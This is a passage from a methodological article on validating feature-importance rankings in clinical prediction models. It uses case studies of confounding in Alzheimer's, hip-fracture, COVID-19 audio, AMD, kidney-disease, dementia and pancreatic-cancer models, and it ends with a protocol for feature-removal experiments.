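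The top features of the unmatched models included vaccines, abnormal stool contents, high blood pressure, hyperlipidaemia (high levels of cholesterol or other fats in the blood) and cataract. After matching, the top features were memory complaints, hyperlipidaemia, dizziness, cataract, heart failure and osteoarthritis. Memory loss and hyperlipidaemia became more important, while high blood pressure and a pain rating scale became less important. Tang and colleagues conclude that high blood pressure may reflect ageing or general ill health more than Alzheimer's disease. Memory loss mattered mainly in the models closest to diagnosis, where it is probably a symptom of Alzheimer's that had not yet been diagnosed.

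Cataract stayed near the top of the ranking after matching. A remaining age gap is unlikely to explain this, because both groups had an average age of 74.1 in the model for one year before diagnosis. Race and ethnicity were less well balanced, with a standardised difference of 0.22, and 12.4% of the controls were Black compared with 6.7% of the patients. Poor eyesight might have a real connection with dementia, or people who attend eye clinics at UCSF might also be more likely to reach its memory clinic.

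The ranking method could also explain cataract's place in the ranking. Tang and colleagues used Gini importance, which favours common conditions because a split on a rare one separates few patients. In a model with an AUROC of 0.58, much of the ranking may be noise of this kind. They retrained one matched model 40 times on shuffled diagnoses, and the real model had a higher AUROC than all 40 (P = 0.024, the smallest value that 40 shuffles can give). But they tested only the model for one day before diagnosis, and they compared only AUROC. Comparing each feature's importance with its importance in the shuffled models would have shown whether cataract's importance was greater than expected by chance.

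The separate models for men are the least trustworthy. Their AUROC after matching ranged from 0.41 to 0.75 across the five time points, and a model that does worse than guessing gives no evidence about which conditions matter in men.

### Hip fractures and the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied an image model, which has no named features to rank. They tested whether it depended on suspect variables by matching the test patients so that those variables no longer predicted fracture.

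Researchers trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the same images, they could also identify the scanner model almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and predict fairly well whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). A model that used only such hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

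They then built test sets with 207 fracture images and about as many non-fracture images, chosen to resemble the fracture images in more and more respects.

| Test images without a fracture | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body-mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

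When all the matching variables were balanced, the model's performance was indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The random selection rules out the smaller test set as the cause of the drop. A team that had matched only on age and sex would have seen performance fall by 0.02 and approved the model.

The result does not hold for every model that reads X-rays. Badgeley and colleagues had compressed each image to ten numbers before fitting, which was unlikely to preserve a thin crack in the bone, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. They ran the same test on an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on. That model cropped the image to the hip joint, kept far more detail, and had about twice as many training images.

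### COVID-19 in recorded voices

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that software could detect COVID-19 from recorded coughs, breaths or speech, and 44 of them gave scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) collected recordings for the British government from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them infected (*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*). On a random split of these people, their best model reached an AUROC of 0.846 from a single spoken sentence.

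About two fifths of the volunteers came from a national testing service, which people used mostly because they had symptoms. The rest came from a survey of randomly selected people, among whom infection was less common. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. A single yes-or-no question about symptoms would therefore score 0.85, matching the neural network. In a general population, where infection without symptoms is more common, the same question would score about 0.73.

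Coppock and colleagues next tested the model on 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched exactly on age band, sex, symptoms and recruitment route. The AUROC fell to 0.619. Retraining on 2,599 matched pairs raised it only to 0.635, so the low score was not simply due to the model learning an easier signal in the original training data instead of a better one.

Even the remaining AUROC of 0.62 may not come from the infection. In a 2022 preprint, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. This should have removed any true sound of COVID-19 and lowered the AUROC to 0.50, but a simpler model's AUROC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. They suspect unmeasured confounders, such as background noise or unreported symptoms, and call the evidence inconclusive.

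### What matching misses, and what it should leave alone

Matching balances only the variables that researchers recorded and chose to match on. It also reduces the sample size. In the COVID-19 study, 67,842 participants yielded a matched test set of 1,814. A model trained on matched patients is a research tool that should not be used in a clinic without recalibration, because matching can change how common the disease is in the training data. About 11% of Tang and colleagues' matched training patients had Alzheimer's disease, compared with 0.3% of the people in their test set.

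An analyst can also over-match, which means balancing the groups on something that the disease itself causes. This hides real signs of the disease. In an invented example, early dementia makes people fall, so 30% of 1,000 future patients have had a fall, compared with 10% of 1,000 controls. Everyone who falls then visits the hospital often, and so does a fifth of everyone else.

| | Frequent visitors | Of these, fell | Infrequent visitors | Of these, fell |
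|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 440 | 300 | 560 | 0 |
| Controls | 280 | 100 | 720 | 0 |

If the analyst matches on frequency of visits, 440 of every 1,000 controls must be frequent visitors, and about 157 of those will have had a fall. The share of controls with a fall rises from 10% to 16%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. Falls would drop in the ranking although nothing about the disease has changed. Tang and colleagues matched on numbers of visits and of recorded items, so their matched ranking may understate early signs that send people to a doctor. Ranking the features again without matching on those two variables would show which conditions' ranks depend on that choice.

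Whether a variable is safe to match on depends on the research question. Coughing is a consequence of COVID-19, so matching on it would be a mistake in a study of whether infection changes the voice. Coppock and colleagues were right to match on it because they wanted to know whether a recording adds anything to a questionnaire. They also simulated a general population in which 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. The recordings scored 0.733 there, a model using symptoms and demographics scored 0.757, and the two together scored 0.787. The recordings contained information about infection, but people could have reported most of it in a questionnaire.

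In the hip study, the priority of an X-ray order depends partly on whether the doctor suspects a fracture. Matching on priority did no harm, because the urgency of the order doesn't change whether a fracture is visible on the X-ray.

### Hyperlipidaemia and osteoporosis outside the model

Tang and colleagues treated the matched ranking as a list of hypotheses and followed up on two conditions from it. Hyperlipidaemia was important at all five time points. Osteoporosis became important about three years before diagnosis, mainly in women.

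| Check | Hyperlipidaemia | Osteoporosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of Alzheimer's diagnosis at other hospitals, relative to people without the condition | 1.52 | 1.81 |
| The same, adjusted for demographics and visits | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| Genes on the network paths to Alzheimer's disease | *APOE*, *INS*, *ALB* and others | *IL6*, *TNF*, *INS* and others |
| Shared genetic region | *APOE* | *MS4A6A*, in women only |

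The other hospitals were five more University of California centres, where the team compared 364,289 people with hyperlipidaemia, and 68,940 with osteoporosis, with equal numbers of matched people without the condition. The results are good evidence that the associations are not specific to one hospital's patients. They are weaker evidence about biology because the new records came from the same kind of billing and care. People diagnosed with high cholesterol see doctors regularly, so their doctors have more chances to notice dementia. Adjusting for demographics and visits removed half of the excess risk for hyperlipidaemia, but the number of visits is only a rough measure of medical attention, so the adjustment may have missed part of this effect.

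The claim that osteoporosis matters only in women is also weakly supported so far. The association was not significant in men (P = 0.46), but only about a sixth of the people with osteoporosis were men.

Genetic data avoid many of these problems, since doctors' habits cannot alter the genes a person was born with. Researchers scan the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people for variants that are more common in those with a given trait. If two traits are associated with variants in the same stretch of DNA, a method called colocalisation estimates the probability that a single variant affects both.

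For hyperlipidaemia, the shared region contained *APOE*, a gene for a protein that carries fats. One form of *APOE* has long been known to raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so the finding confirms that the model picked up something real. It does not show that high cholesterol leads to dementia. Mendelian randomisation tests that by checking whether people who inherit cholesterol-raising variants get the disease more often. In *Associations of Blood Lipid Traits with Cognitive-Related Outcomes* (2026), inherited high LDL cholesterol had an odds ratio of 1.182 for Alzheimer's disease. Without the variants near *APOE*, the odds ratio fell to 1.040, with a confidence interval that included 1. For comparison, *Combining evidence from Mendelian randomization and colocalization* gives an odds ratio of 1.53 for coronary heart disease, where cholesterol is an accepted cause.

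The simplest reading is that *APOE* affects both cholesterol and the brain. It would then be a confounder that matching on age and visits could not remove, and hyperlipidaemia would be a proxy for the gene. Causation could also run from Alzheimer's disease to hyperlipidaemia. *Robust methods in Mendelian randomization via penalization of heterogeneous causal estimates* cites evidence that the disease alters how the body handles fats.

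The osteoporosis result is more surprising. Near the gene *MS4A6A*, the probability that Alzheimer's disease and low heel-bone density share a variant was 0.998 in women but 0.003 in men. Sample size probably does not explain this difference, because the genetic study included more men than women. This is the strongest support for any of the unexpected features. However, the team first looked for any region the two traits had in common and then tested the one it found. Because many regions are linked to bone density, some overlap could arise even for a condition unrelated to dementia. Haemorrhoids became important in the matched models at the same time as osteoporosis, and testing them the same way would have been a useful control.

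### Genes that connect to everything

Tang and colleagues also used SPOKE, a knowledge network that links diseases, genes and drugs wherever databases or publications report a relationship. They took the top 25 features of each matched model and traced every shortest path from these features to Alzheimer's disease. Genes that recurred on these paths included *APOE*, *AKT1*, *INS*, *ALB*, *IL1B*, *TNF*, *IL6* and *SOD1*.

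Four of the eight are among the ten most studied human genes, as Dolgin (2018), in *ヒト遺伝子のヒット・ランキング*, ranked them by number of papers. The database DisGeNET links three of them (*TNF*, *IL6* and *AKT1*) to about 96% of its disease classes. Such genes will turn up on the paths from almost any list. If a gene is linked to Alzheimer's disease and to a share *q* of all other diseases, the chance that it connects at least one of 25 random conditions to Alzheimer's disease is

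$$1-(1-q)^{25}$$

The chance that at least one of 25 random conditions is linked to a given gene is 93% if the gene is linked to one disease in ten, and 22% if it is linked to one in a hundred. The network can suggest mechanisms for a researcher to test, but the paths are not evidence that the model's features are right without the result for 25 random conditions. The paths also did not include *MS4A6A*, the most novel genetic finding.

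The imbalance arises because scientists study some genes far more than others. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that 100 of about 20,000 genes account for more than a quarter of the papers in one large survey. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, compared the number of papers on each disease–gene pair with measurements of gene activity from more than 41,000 patients. The two were unrelated (Spearman correlation −0.003), and the measurements supported only 19.5% of the published links. The other 80% are not necessarily false, because some real links, such as *BRCA1* in breast cancer, don't affect gene activity. Cancer is an extreme case. *Use of Publication Dynamics to Distinguish Cancer Genes and Bystander Genes* reports that 87.7% of the human genes with any published papers have at least one that mentions cancer, though most researchers believe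 that only a few hundred genes drive the disease.

Checking a model against a reference list built from publications can also wrongly penalize it for finding little-known genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that these genes often appear among the hits of large experiments, but scientists drop them when they write up the results.

Better network tests account for how many links each item has. Himmelstein, Zietz and colleagues (2023) introduced one such search in *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related*. *Can AI reveal the next generation of high-impact bone genomics targets?* explains that the search tests whether two items have more paths between them than expected from their numbers of links. The usual way to find the expected number is to shuffle the network's links many times while keeping each item's total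 the same. Ghosh, Gillenwater and colleagues (2026), in *HetNetEX*, calculate it directly, which is faster for long paths. In simulations, their rankings agreed closely with those from shuffling.

### Random lists as a control

The case for comparing against random lists is clearest in breast cancer. Researchers often measure the activity of a set of genes, called a signature, and argue that its biology matters because the signature predicts how long patients live. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested signatures unrelated to cancer on 295 patients, including one from the blood of people who had laughed after a meal and another from the brains of bullied mice. Both were significantly associated with survival.

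One study compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight signatures failed to outperform 95% of their random sets at predicting patient outcome, including 11 that did worse than the median set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with outcome (P < 0.05).

The reason is that cell division is a confounder, much as age is in hospital records. Tumours whose cells divide quickly are more dangerous, and cell division changes the activity of many genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes that are active alongside *PCNA*, a standard marker of dividing cells, in healthy tissue. The index was correlated with 58% of the genes measured. After they adjusted for it, most signatures lost nearly all their power to predict survival. Deleting the known cell-division genes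 from a signature did not remove the confounding, because many other genes carry the same information.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that a real signature predicts in a stated direction and works in several groups of patients, while a random one that succeeds in one group should fail in the next. The first point is fair, because Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction. The second does not vindicate the breast cancer signatures, because an association produced by a confounder will replicate in every group where that confounder is present. When Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison in another group of patients, only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets, an even smaller share than in the first group.

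Random gene lists fail to predict outcome in some other diseases. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that, of more than 5 million random signatures, only 1,138 predicted outcome in all of three patient groups, and none of those did so in a fourth. Researchers therefore have to measure how hard it is for a random list to predict outcome in each disease.

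The same control works for a clinical importance ranking. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 random lists of the same length, puts each through every step that the real list went through, and counts the number *b* that do at least as well. With *N* random lists,

$$P=\frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

If 30 of 1,000 random lists match the real one, P is 0.031.

The random lists have to contain features about as well known as those in the real list. Suppose that a database links 2,000 of 20,000 genes to a disease, and that 15 of a model's top 50 genes are among those 2,000. Drawing 50 genes at random from all 20,000 would yield about 5 linked genes. But if the laboratory measured mostly well-studied genes, 30% of which are linked to the disease in the database, 50 genes drawn at random from those measured would include about 15, so the model would have done no better than chance. For diagnoses, the random lists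 should contain conditions that are about as common as those in the real list and affect people of about the same age.

### Unexpected features as candidate discoveries

A feature missing from the reference list may be a fault in the data or something medicine has not yet noticed. In January 2026, the AI company Goodfire reported a possible case of the latter in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Goodfire examined Pleiades, Prima Mente's model that reads fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. A classifier built on Pleiades had learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people. About half were patients, and the two groups were well matched on age and sex.

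The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's disease. They broke the model's internal activity into components and found that nine accounted for most of its diagnostic performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments, which nobody had systematically studied in Alzheimer's.

To test the idea without the large model, they fitted a logistic regression to 11 measures of fragment length and tried it on 25 people from a separate study.

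| Measures used | AUROC in the separate study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals overlap too much for a sample of 25 people to establish that fragment length is the better marker. The regression did no better than guessing on patients with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is some evidence that it isn't detecting a general sign of brain disease. The differences in fragment length could instead come from blood handling, because cells that break down in the tube release their own DNA. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder or the way the samples were collected. GEN reports that Prima Mente has begun studies that follow people over time, which could show whether fragment lengths change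 before symptoms do.

Other discoveries of this type are at an earlier stage. The Picower Institute has announced that FINGERS-7B, a model that combines several kinds of molecular data, identified new markers of Alzheimer's disease before memory loss. These markers will need the same checks on new patients and on how the samples were handled.

NIH's *New Alzheimer’s blood test may tell when symptoms are around the corner* (2026) reports the kind of result that would be persuasive, though for a different blood marker, small loops of RNA. People with high levels of these loops had nearly triple the risk of developing symptoms. The researchers also found that the loops predicted progression better than the leading blood test.

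Proving that a feature is part of the disease usually takes laboratory work. Haynes and colleagues describe how their group linked the gene *PTK7* to lung cancer by pooling gene-activity data from many studies. The gene was then so obscure that nobody knew what normally activates its protein, and no list of known cancer genes would have supported the link. Other researchers later built a drug that attacks cells carrying the protein. It shrank tumours in laboratory models more effectively than standard chemotherapy, and by 2018 it had completed a first safety trial in patients.

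## Experiments that remove suspect features and retrain

Deleting a suspect feature and retraining the model requires only the original data and some computing time, whereas matched cohorts and genetic checks require carefully chosen patients or outside databases. But the result is easy to misread because the remaining features may supply the same information, as the other age-linked conditions did for cataract.

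### A model that ranked sample type first

Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) slowly destroys the centre of the retina, and doctors usually diagnose it from images of the eye. In *CACTUS as a Reliable Tool for Early Classification of Age-related Macular Degeneration*, Gherardini, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) tried to classify the disease without these images. They sorted 29,908 people from several European studies into five stages, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (late disease), using features covering genes, diet, medicines, blood tests and eyesight.

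Their program, CACTUS, first replaces each number with "high" or "low", using the cutoff that best separates the stages. It then gives every value a significance in each stage. In the simplest of three variants, significance depends only on how strongly the value is associated with the stage. The other two, called degree and PageRank, multiply this by a measure of how well connected the value is in a network of values that occur together. To classify a person, the program adds up the significance of that person's values for each stage and picks the stage with the highest total.

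A value ranks high if its significance differs between stages:

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\big|\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_j(x)\big|$$

Here $\sigma_i(x)$ is the significance of value *x* in stage *i*, and 10 is the number of pairs among the five stages. A feature's score is the average over its values. If the significance of a value rises in equal steps from 0.2 in stage 0 to 0.6 in stage 4, that value scores 0.2, about the same as age.

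This formula weights every pair of stages equally, however few people are in them. Seven of the ten pairs involve stage 3 or stage 4, which together contain only 7% of the participants. The score of a field with many missing values can therefore depend on a few hundred people.

The table shows part of the PageRank ranking before and after the researchers removed features they considered irrelevant or too sparse.

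| Feature | First score | First position | Position after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_ldl_ps | 0.385 | 1 | Removed |
| Crp_ps | 0.261 | 2 | Removed |
| Age | 0.209 | 3 | 1 |
| Multivitamin supplements | 0.135 | 5 | 4 |
| Mineral supplements | 0.134 | 6 | 2 |
| High cholesterol | 0.120 | 7 | 5 |
| Total genetic score for AMD | 0.116 | 9 | 6 |
| Drugs against blood clots | 0.110 | 10 | 8 |

The first two fields appear to record the type of sample, perhaps plasma or serum, rather than test results, although their names look like LDL cholesterol and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The dataset has separate fields called F_ldl and Crp, which scored only 0.015 and 0.036. Five other blood measurements also have a second field with the suffix "_ps". Gherardini and colleagues do not define the suffix, but they report removing fields that described the type of tissue collected from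 the patient, and the two leading fields disappeared at that point.

F_ldl_ps probably describes a test tube, but a clinician who skimmed this list could easily have taken it for a cholesterol level and approved it, since AMD research does cover blood fats. *Increased high-density lipoprotein levels associated with age-related macular degeneration*, which used data from the same group of European studies, linked the disease to HDL, another form of cholesterol.

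The most likely reason for the high rank is that the dataset pools several studies. If one study stored plasma and another stored serum, and one of them recruited older or sicker people, sample type would predict the stage because it indicates which study a person came from. Gherardini and colleagues did not test this explanation. A table of sample type by study and stage would be enough to check it.

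### What the cut changed

The researchers reduced 173 features to 112 by removing those without biological significance for AMD and those missing for more than half the participants. They also tried using only the nine highest-ranked of the remaining features. The table gives balanced accuracy, which would be 20% with guessing.

| Variant of the program | 173 features | 112 features | 9 features |
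|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 33% | 26% | 31% |
| Probabilistic | 32% | 33% | 29% |
| PageRank | 34% | 34% | 29% |

Gherardini and colleagues report that removing the features lowered performance by 0 to 2 percentage points. That is true of two of the variants, but their table shows a 7-point loss for the degree variant. The 26% figure may not be a misprint, because it is consistent with their remark that this variant did better with nine features than with 112. The degree variant scores a value by the total strength of its links to other values. Removing 61 features also removes many links, which could explain why this variant lost the most.

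The PageRank result is more useful and suggests that the model did not need the sample-type fields. But the researchers removed sparse fields in the same step. Some of those were probably diet questions asked only in certain studies, so they could also have revealed which study a person came from. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to fit the model four times: with all features, without the implausible ones, without the sparse ones, and without either.

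They write that the new ranking revealed the underlying biology of AMD. That result was almost guaranteed, since they had just removed the features they thought had no biological connection to it. Retraining also contributed little to the new order. Deleting the top two features from the old list would have put age first, high cholesterol fifth and anti-clotting drugs eighth, which is where they ended up. CACTUS scores each value largely on its own, so deleting one feature barely affects the others. In a regression or a tree model, the deleted feature's importance would have moved to features that carry similar information, and the new ranking might have exposed them.

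The new ranking also has problems. Average age rises with every stage, from 69.6 in stage 0 to 78.4 in stage 4, so many features could rank high only because they correlate with age. Supplements ranked second and fourth, and the researchers acknowledge that people with advanced AMD are more inclined to take them. For those people, supplements are a treatment taken after diagnosis.

The original 173 features included three fields for anti-VEGF drugs, which doctors inject into the eye to treat a late form of the disease. The highest of these ranked only 35th. A drug that patients receive only in stage 4 affects just four of the ten pairs in the formula, so a nearly certain sign of late disease can rank too low for anyone to check it for leakage.

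The researchers tested the model on held-out people from the same pooled dataset, where any link between sample type and stage would be the same as in training. They could have run a better test by training on all the studies but one and testing on the one left out, which would have shown whether the fields helped with people recruited elsewhere.

### Deleting the top features in steps

Deleting features in steps shows how quickly a model runs out of substitutes, which a single deletion cannot show. Yang and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, using a public dataset of 400 records, 250 of them from people with chronic kidney disease. Their tree-based model used 24 fields and classified 99.0% of held-out records correctly.

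They ranked the fields by SHAP and deleted them cumulatively from the top, refitting the model after each deletion. They removed high blood pressure first, then albumin in the urine, then diabetes, and accuracy was still 98.0%. It fell to 95.5% after five deletions and to 90.7% after eight, a third of the fields. The AUROC was still 0.986 at that point, so the model could rank patients almost perfectly without the eight fields it had relied on most.

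Deleting single fields was even less informative. Removing urine specific gravity reduced accuracy the most, by 2.4 percentage points, or about one and a third extra errors per test group of 56 records. Yang and Zhao could not distinguish the effect of removing any single field from ordinary variation between groups. The top fields in the deletion ranking also differed from those in the SHAP ranking.

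Deleting fields by medical group gave a much clearer result:

| Fields removed | Fields left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 99.0% |
| Creatinine and urea | 22 | 98.9% |
| Urine tests | 18 | 95.6% |
| Blood-cell measures and anaemia | 19 | 99.3% |
| All three groups | 11 | 89.2% |

Doctors define kidney disease partly by creatinine, yet removing it together with urea barely reduced the model's performance. The losses from removing each of the three groups separately add up to 3.3 points, but removing all three at once reduced performance by 9.9 points. When only one group was removed, the other two made up for part of the loss.

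Yang and Zhao also retrained the model on only the seven fields that could plausibly precede a diagnosis, such as age, blood pressure and diabetes. It reached an accuracy of 83.7% and an AUROC of 0.96. Even these figures may be too high, since kidney disease raises blood pressure and the records have no dates to show which came first.

The pattern of empty fields can also help a model predict kidney disease, and this information is harder to delete. Records of people with kidney disease lacked 3.6 fields on average, compared with 0.7 for the other records. Models that received only a list of which fields were empty, with no medical values, reached AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.88. Deleting creatinine leaves the gaps in other columns, and filling them in may not hide them, as with the oxygen ratio in intensive care.

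The stepwise experiment would have been easier to interpret if Yang and Zhao had recomputed the SHAP ranking after each deletion instead of keeping the original order, because the ranking can change each time a field is removed. They also could have deleted random sets of eight fields for comparison. Such sets would contain 2.7 of the top eight on average, and the accuracy lost with them would show how much of the 8-point fall came from losing those particular fields.

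### What age achieves alone

In a model of an age-related disease, the most informative test is often to remove every feature except age. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, came close to this with a dementia risk score. They used data on about 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers, who joined between the ages of 40 and 69 and had a median follow-up of 16.6 years. They selected 38 of 7,977 candidate features. They then started with age, the most important, and added the others one by one, refitting the model each time and testing it on 50,041 people held back from training.

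| Features | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.500 | 0.023 |
| Age only | 0.799 | 0.076 |
| All 38 | 0.854 | 0.142 |

Average precision is the share of flagged people who later develop dementia, averaged as the threshold falls and the model finds more of the cases. Age alone supplied 84% of the full model's improvement over guessing in AUROC, but about 45% in average precision. The other 37 features did little to improve the overall ordering of people by risk but nearly doubled the average precision, which matters if a clinic can invite only those at highest risk. An age-only baseline should therefore be reported with both figures. The first 21 features produced almost all the gain in AUROC, so the ranking of the last 17 is weak evidence of which features AUROC depends on.

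Three published dementia scores had average precisions of 0.064, 0.044 and 0.032, all lower than that of age alone in the same test group. The comparison is somewhat biased against the scores, because Kavaklı and Tek filled in missing answers with random values, whereas everyone's age was known. But they also cite Norwegian research in which several such scores did no better than age and education together. A score can therefore consist entirely of recognised risk factors and still predict dementia no better than basic demographic facts such as age.

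The baseline depends on who is in the dataset. Age separates people well when they range from 40 to 69, but it could barely separate patients in a clinic where all of them were between 65 and 69. Developers should also report the full model's AUROC within narrow age bands, which measures nearly the same thing as matching on age but doesn't discard patients.

Gherardini and colleagues reported no age-only result for AMD. Their top nine features reached 29% to 31%, compared with 20% for guessing, and age might account for most of that difference.

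The dementia study also removed suspect fields before fitting any models. Kavaklı and Tek excluded 3,452 database entries, 2,692 of them because they could leak the outcome or were recorded later, and 243 because they described how the study was run or when measurements took place. They chose these exclusions without looking at a ranking or at any field's association with dementia. Because they did not prune the list until it looked right, the resulting list can still differ from what they expected.

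The researchers' exclusions still missed some odd features. In five of its ten runs, the selection procedure chose the height of the box that participants sat on during a body measurement, which may have reflected the participant's height or the equipment at a particular assessment centre. The feature did not enter the score because the researchers required it to be chosen in at least eight runs.

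Kavaklı and Tek also tried to remove the information in missing values. They replaced each gap with a value drawn at random from other participants, so that a filled-in entry would look like any other. With this change, the strongest competing score's AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.841 and its average precision from 0.127 to 0.118. This suggests that some of the score's performance came from the gaps, although noise from the random values could also have lowered it.

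### Leaving out the last months before a diagnosis

Some features are suspect only because of when they appear. Jaundice is a genuine sign of pancreatic cancer, but a warning based on it comes too late to be of much use. Deleting every jaundice code would also discard episodes from many years earlier. In *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) instead removed diagnoses recorded in the months before the cancer was diagnosed.

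Researchers trained neural networks on the hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million people in Denmark, of whom 23,985 developed pancreatic cancer. The best network predicted cancer within three years with an AUROC of 0.879. When they trained models without the diagnoses from the last 3, 6 or 12 months before the cancer was found, the AUROC fell to 0.843, 0.829 and 0.827. (The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for the three-month exclusion.) Most of the drop came from excluding the last three months, which contained 15% of the cancer patients' diagnosis codes although their histories covered a median of 17 years.

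The three-month exclusion reduced performance by 0.036 overall, but had a much larger effect at the top of the risk list. Placido and colleagues estimated that cancer was 104.7 times as common among the 1,000 highest-risk people in a million as in a random selection, and 47.6 times as common with the exclusion. For people over 50 and a one-year prediction window, the full model's test results imply that about 320 of the top 1,000 would develop the cancer, compared with about 70 for the model trained without the last three months. Many of the 250 extra cases in the full model's top 1,000 had probably already reached the point where a doctor would suspect cancer.

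The importance scores changed with time before diagnosis, as a clinician would expect. For patients within six months of diagnosis, the leading features included jaundice, abdominal pain, weight loss and other tumours of the digestive system. Further from diagnosis, diabetes became more important. A single ranking for the whole model would have mixed late symptoms with early risk factors.

The researchers also kept only 23 of the roughly 2,000 diagnoses, those already known to be linked to pancreatic cancer. The AUROC was 0.838, which was 0.041 lower than with all the diagnoses. The other diagnoses evidently helped predict who would get cancer in Denmark, though their contribution might not be biological and might not carry over to another health system.

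The full Danish model scored only 0.710 on American military veterans. A new model trained on the veterans' records scored 0.775, still well below the Danish result. The veterans' records contained a median of 188 diagnosis codes per person, compared with 22 in Denmark, so the same code could mean different things in the two systems.

Researchers can count back from the date of a cancer diagnosis in an experiment, but clinicians can't because they don't yet know that date. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* describes an approach closer to real use. Each patient has a prediction date, and the model sees only earlier records. For patients without cancer, this is the date of a randomly chosen visit, and they must have three years of follow-up after it. This treats both groups more alike than trimming only the records of people who later had cancer.

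### Different patients on the list

Two models with the same AUROC can flag different people, so a developer who deletes a feature also needs to know whom the new model misses. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, measured this on 78,475 emergency department visits. They trained two models on the same patients, one with laboratory results and one without. Although they were studying the addition of features, the model without laboratory results is also what a developer would get by removing those results and retraining.

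Both models predicted which patients the hospital would admit, and each put the 20% of visits with the highest scores on an alert list. The models made their predictions three hours after arrival, when about 17% of patients had no laboratory results.

| | With laboratory results | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.802 | 0.767 |
| Share of all admitted patients on the list | 38.4% | 35.9% |
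| Admitted patients who had been tested | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| Admitted patients who had not been tested | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Removing the laboratory results made the model worse on average, but it found more than four times as many of the untested patients who were admitted. The model with laboratory results had learned that untested patients are usually less ill, an example of the recorded suspicion described in the section on audits. It had also shifted weight from age to the laboratory results. Untested patients had no results to compensate, so their age added less to their predicted risk than it did in the model without laboratory results.

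Siddappa and colleagues found almost the same pattern at a second hospital, where the list included 4.9% of untested admitted patients when the model used laboratory results and 22.6% when it did not. As a control, they replaced the laboratory results with random numbers. The list then included 18.7% of these patients, so adding columns and refitting was not enough to cause the problem. Setting separate alert thresholds for tested and untested patients also raised the figure to 18.7%, while the share of all admitted patients on the list fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%.

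Refitting a model changes how it ranks some patients even when the features stay the same. The researchers paired untested patients who had the outcome with untested patients who did not, and kept the pairs that an older model had ordered correctly. A new model with the same inputs but more training data reversed 4.0% to 6.0% of those pairs. (In a similar experiment with chest X-ray reports, the new model reversed 3.5% of the pairs without an X-ray.) An analyst who deletes a feature and finds that 5% of such pairs have reversed should therefore refit the original model with all its features and see how many reverse, before attributing the reversals to the deletion.

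### A protocol for removing features

Each of these studies did part of the experiment well. The following steps combine their better habits and fill the gaps.

1. Write down which features to delete, and why, before ranking them. Information that is unavailable at the time of prediction should come out of every version of the model, so the experiment concerns only features whose role is in doubt. Features that are implausible and features that are merely sparse need separate runs.

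2. Delete features in groups that carry the same information. For AMD, the first group would be every field that describes a sample. The kidney results show why combinations of groups matter too.

3. Repeat the whole fitting procedure, including the filling of gaps, the selection of features and the choice of settings. Some methods fill a gap by looking at similar patients, and Yang and Zhao point out that one feature can then influence the filled-in values of another. If an analyst fills the gaps first and deletes creatinine afterwards, traces of creatinine stay behind in other columns. Settings that suited 173 features may also be wrong for 112.

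4. Use at least 20 random splits of the patients, with the same splits for both models, and report the difference for each split. Repeated splits of one dataset share patients, so the spread of these differences is a guide to stability and not a true confidence interval. AUROC needs a companion, such as average precision or the number of cases among the people at highest risk.

5. Delete random groups of the same size and similar completeness. By the formula given earlier for random lists, a suspect group that costs more accuracy than all of 99 random groups has a P value of 0.01. If it costs no more than a typical random group, there is nothing special about it.

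6. Fit a model with age alone, and one with age and sex. A long list of features below age deserves little attention if the full model barely beats these.

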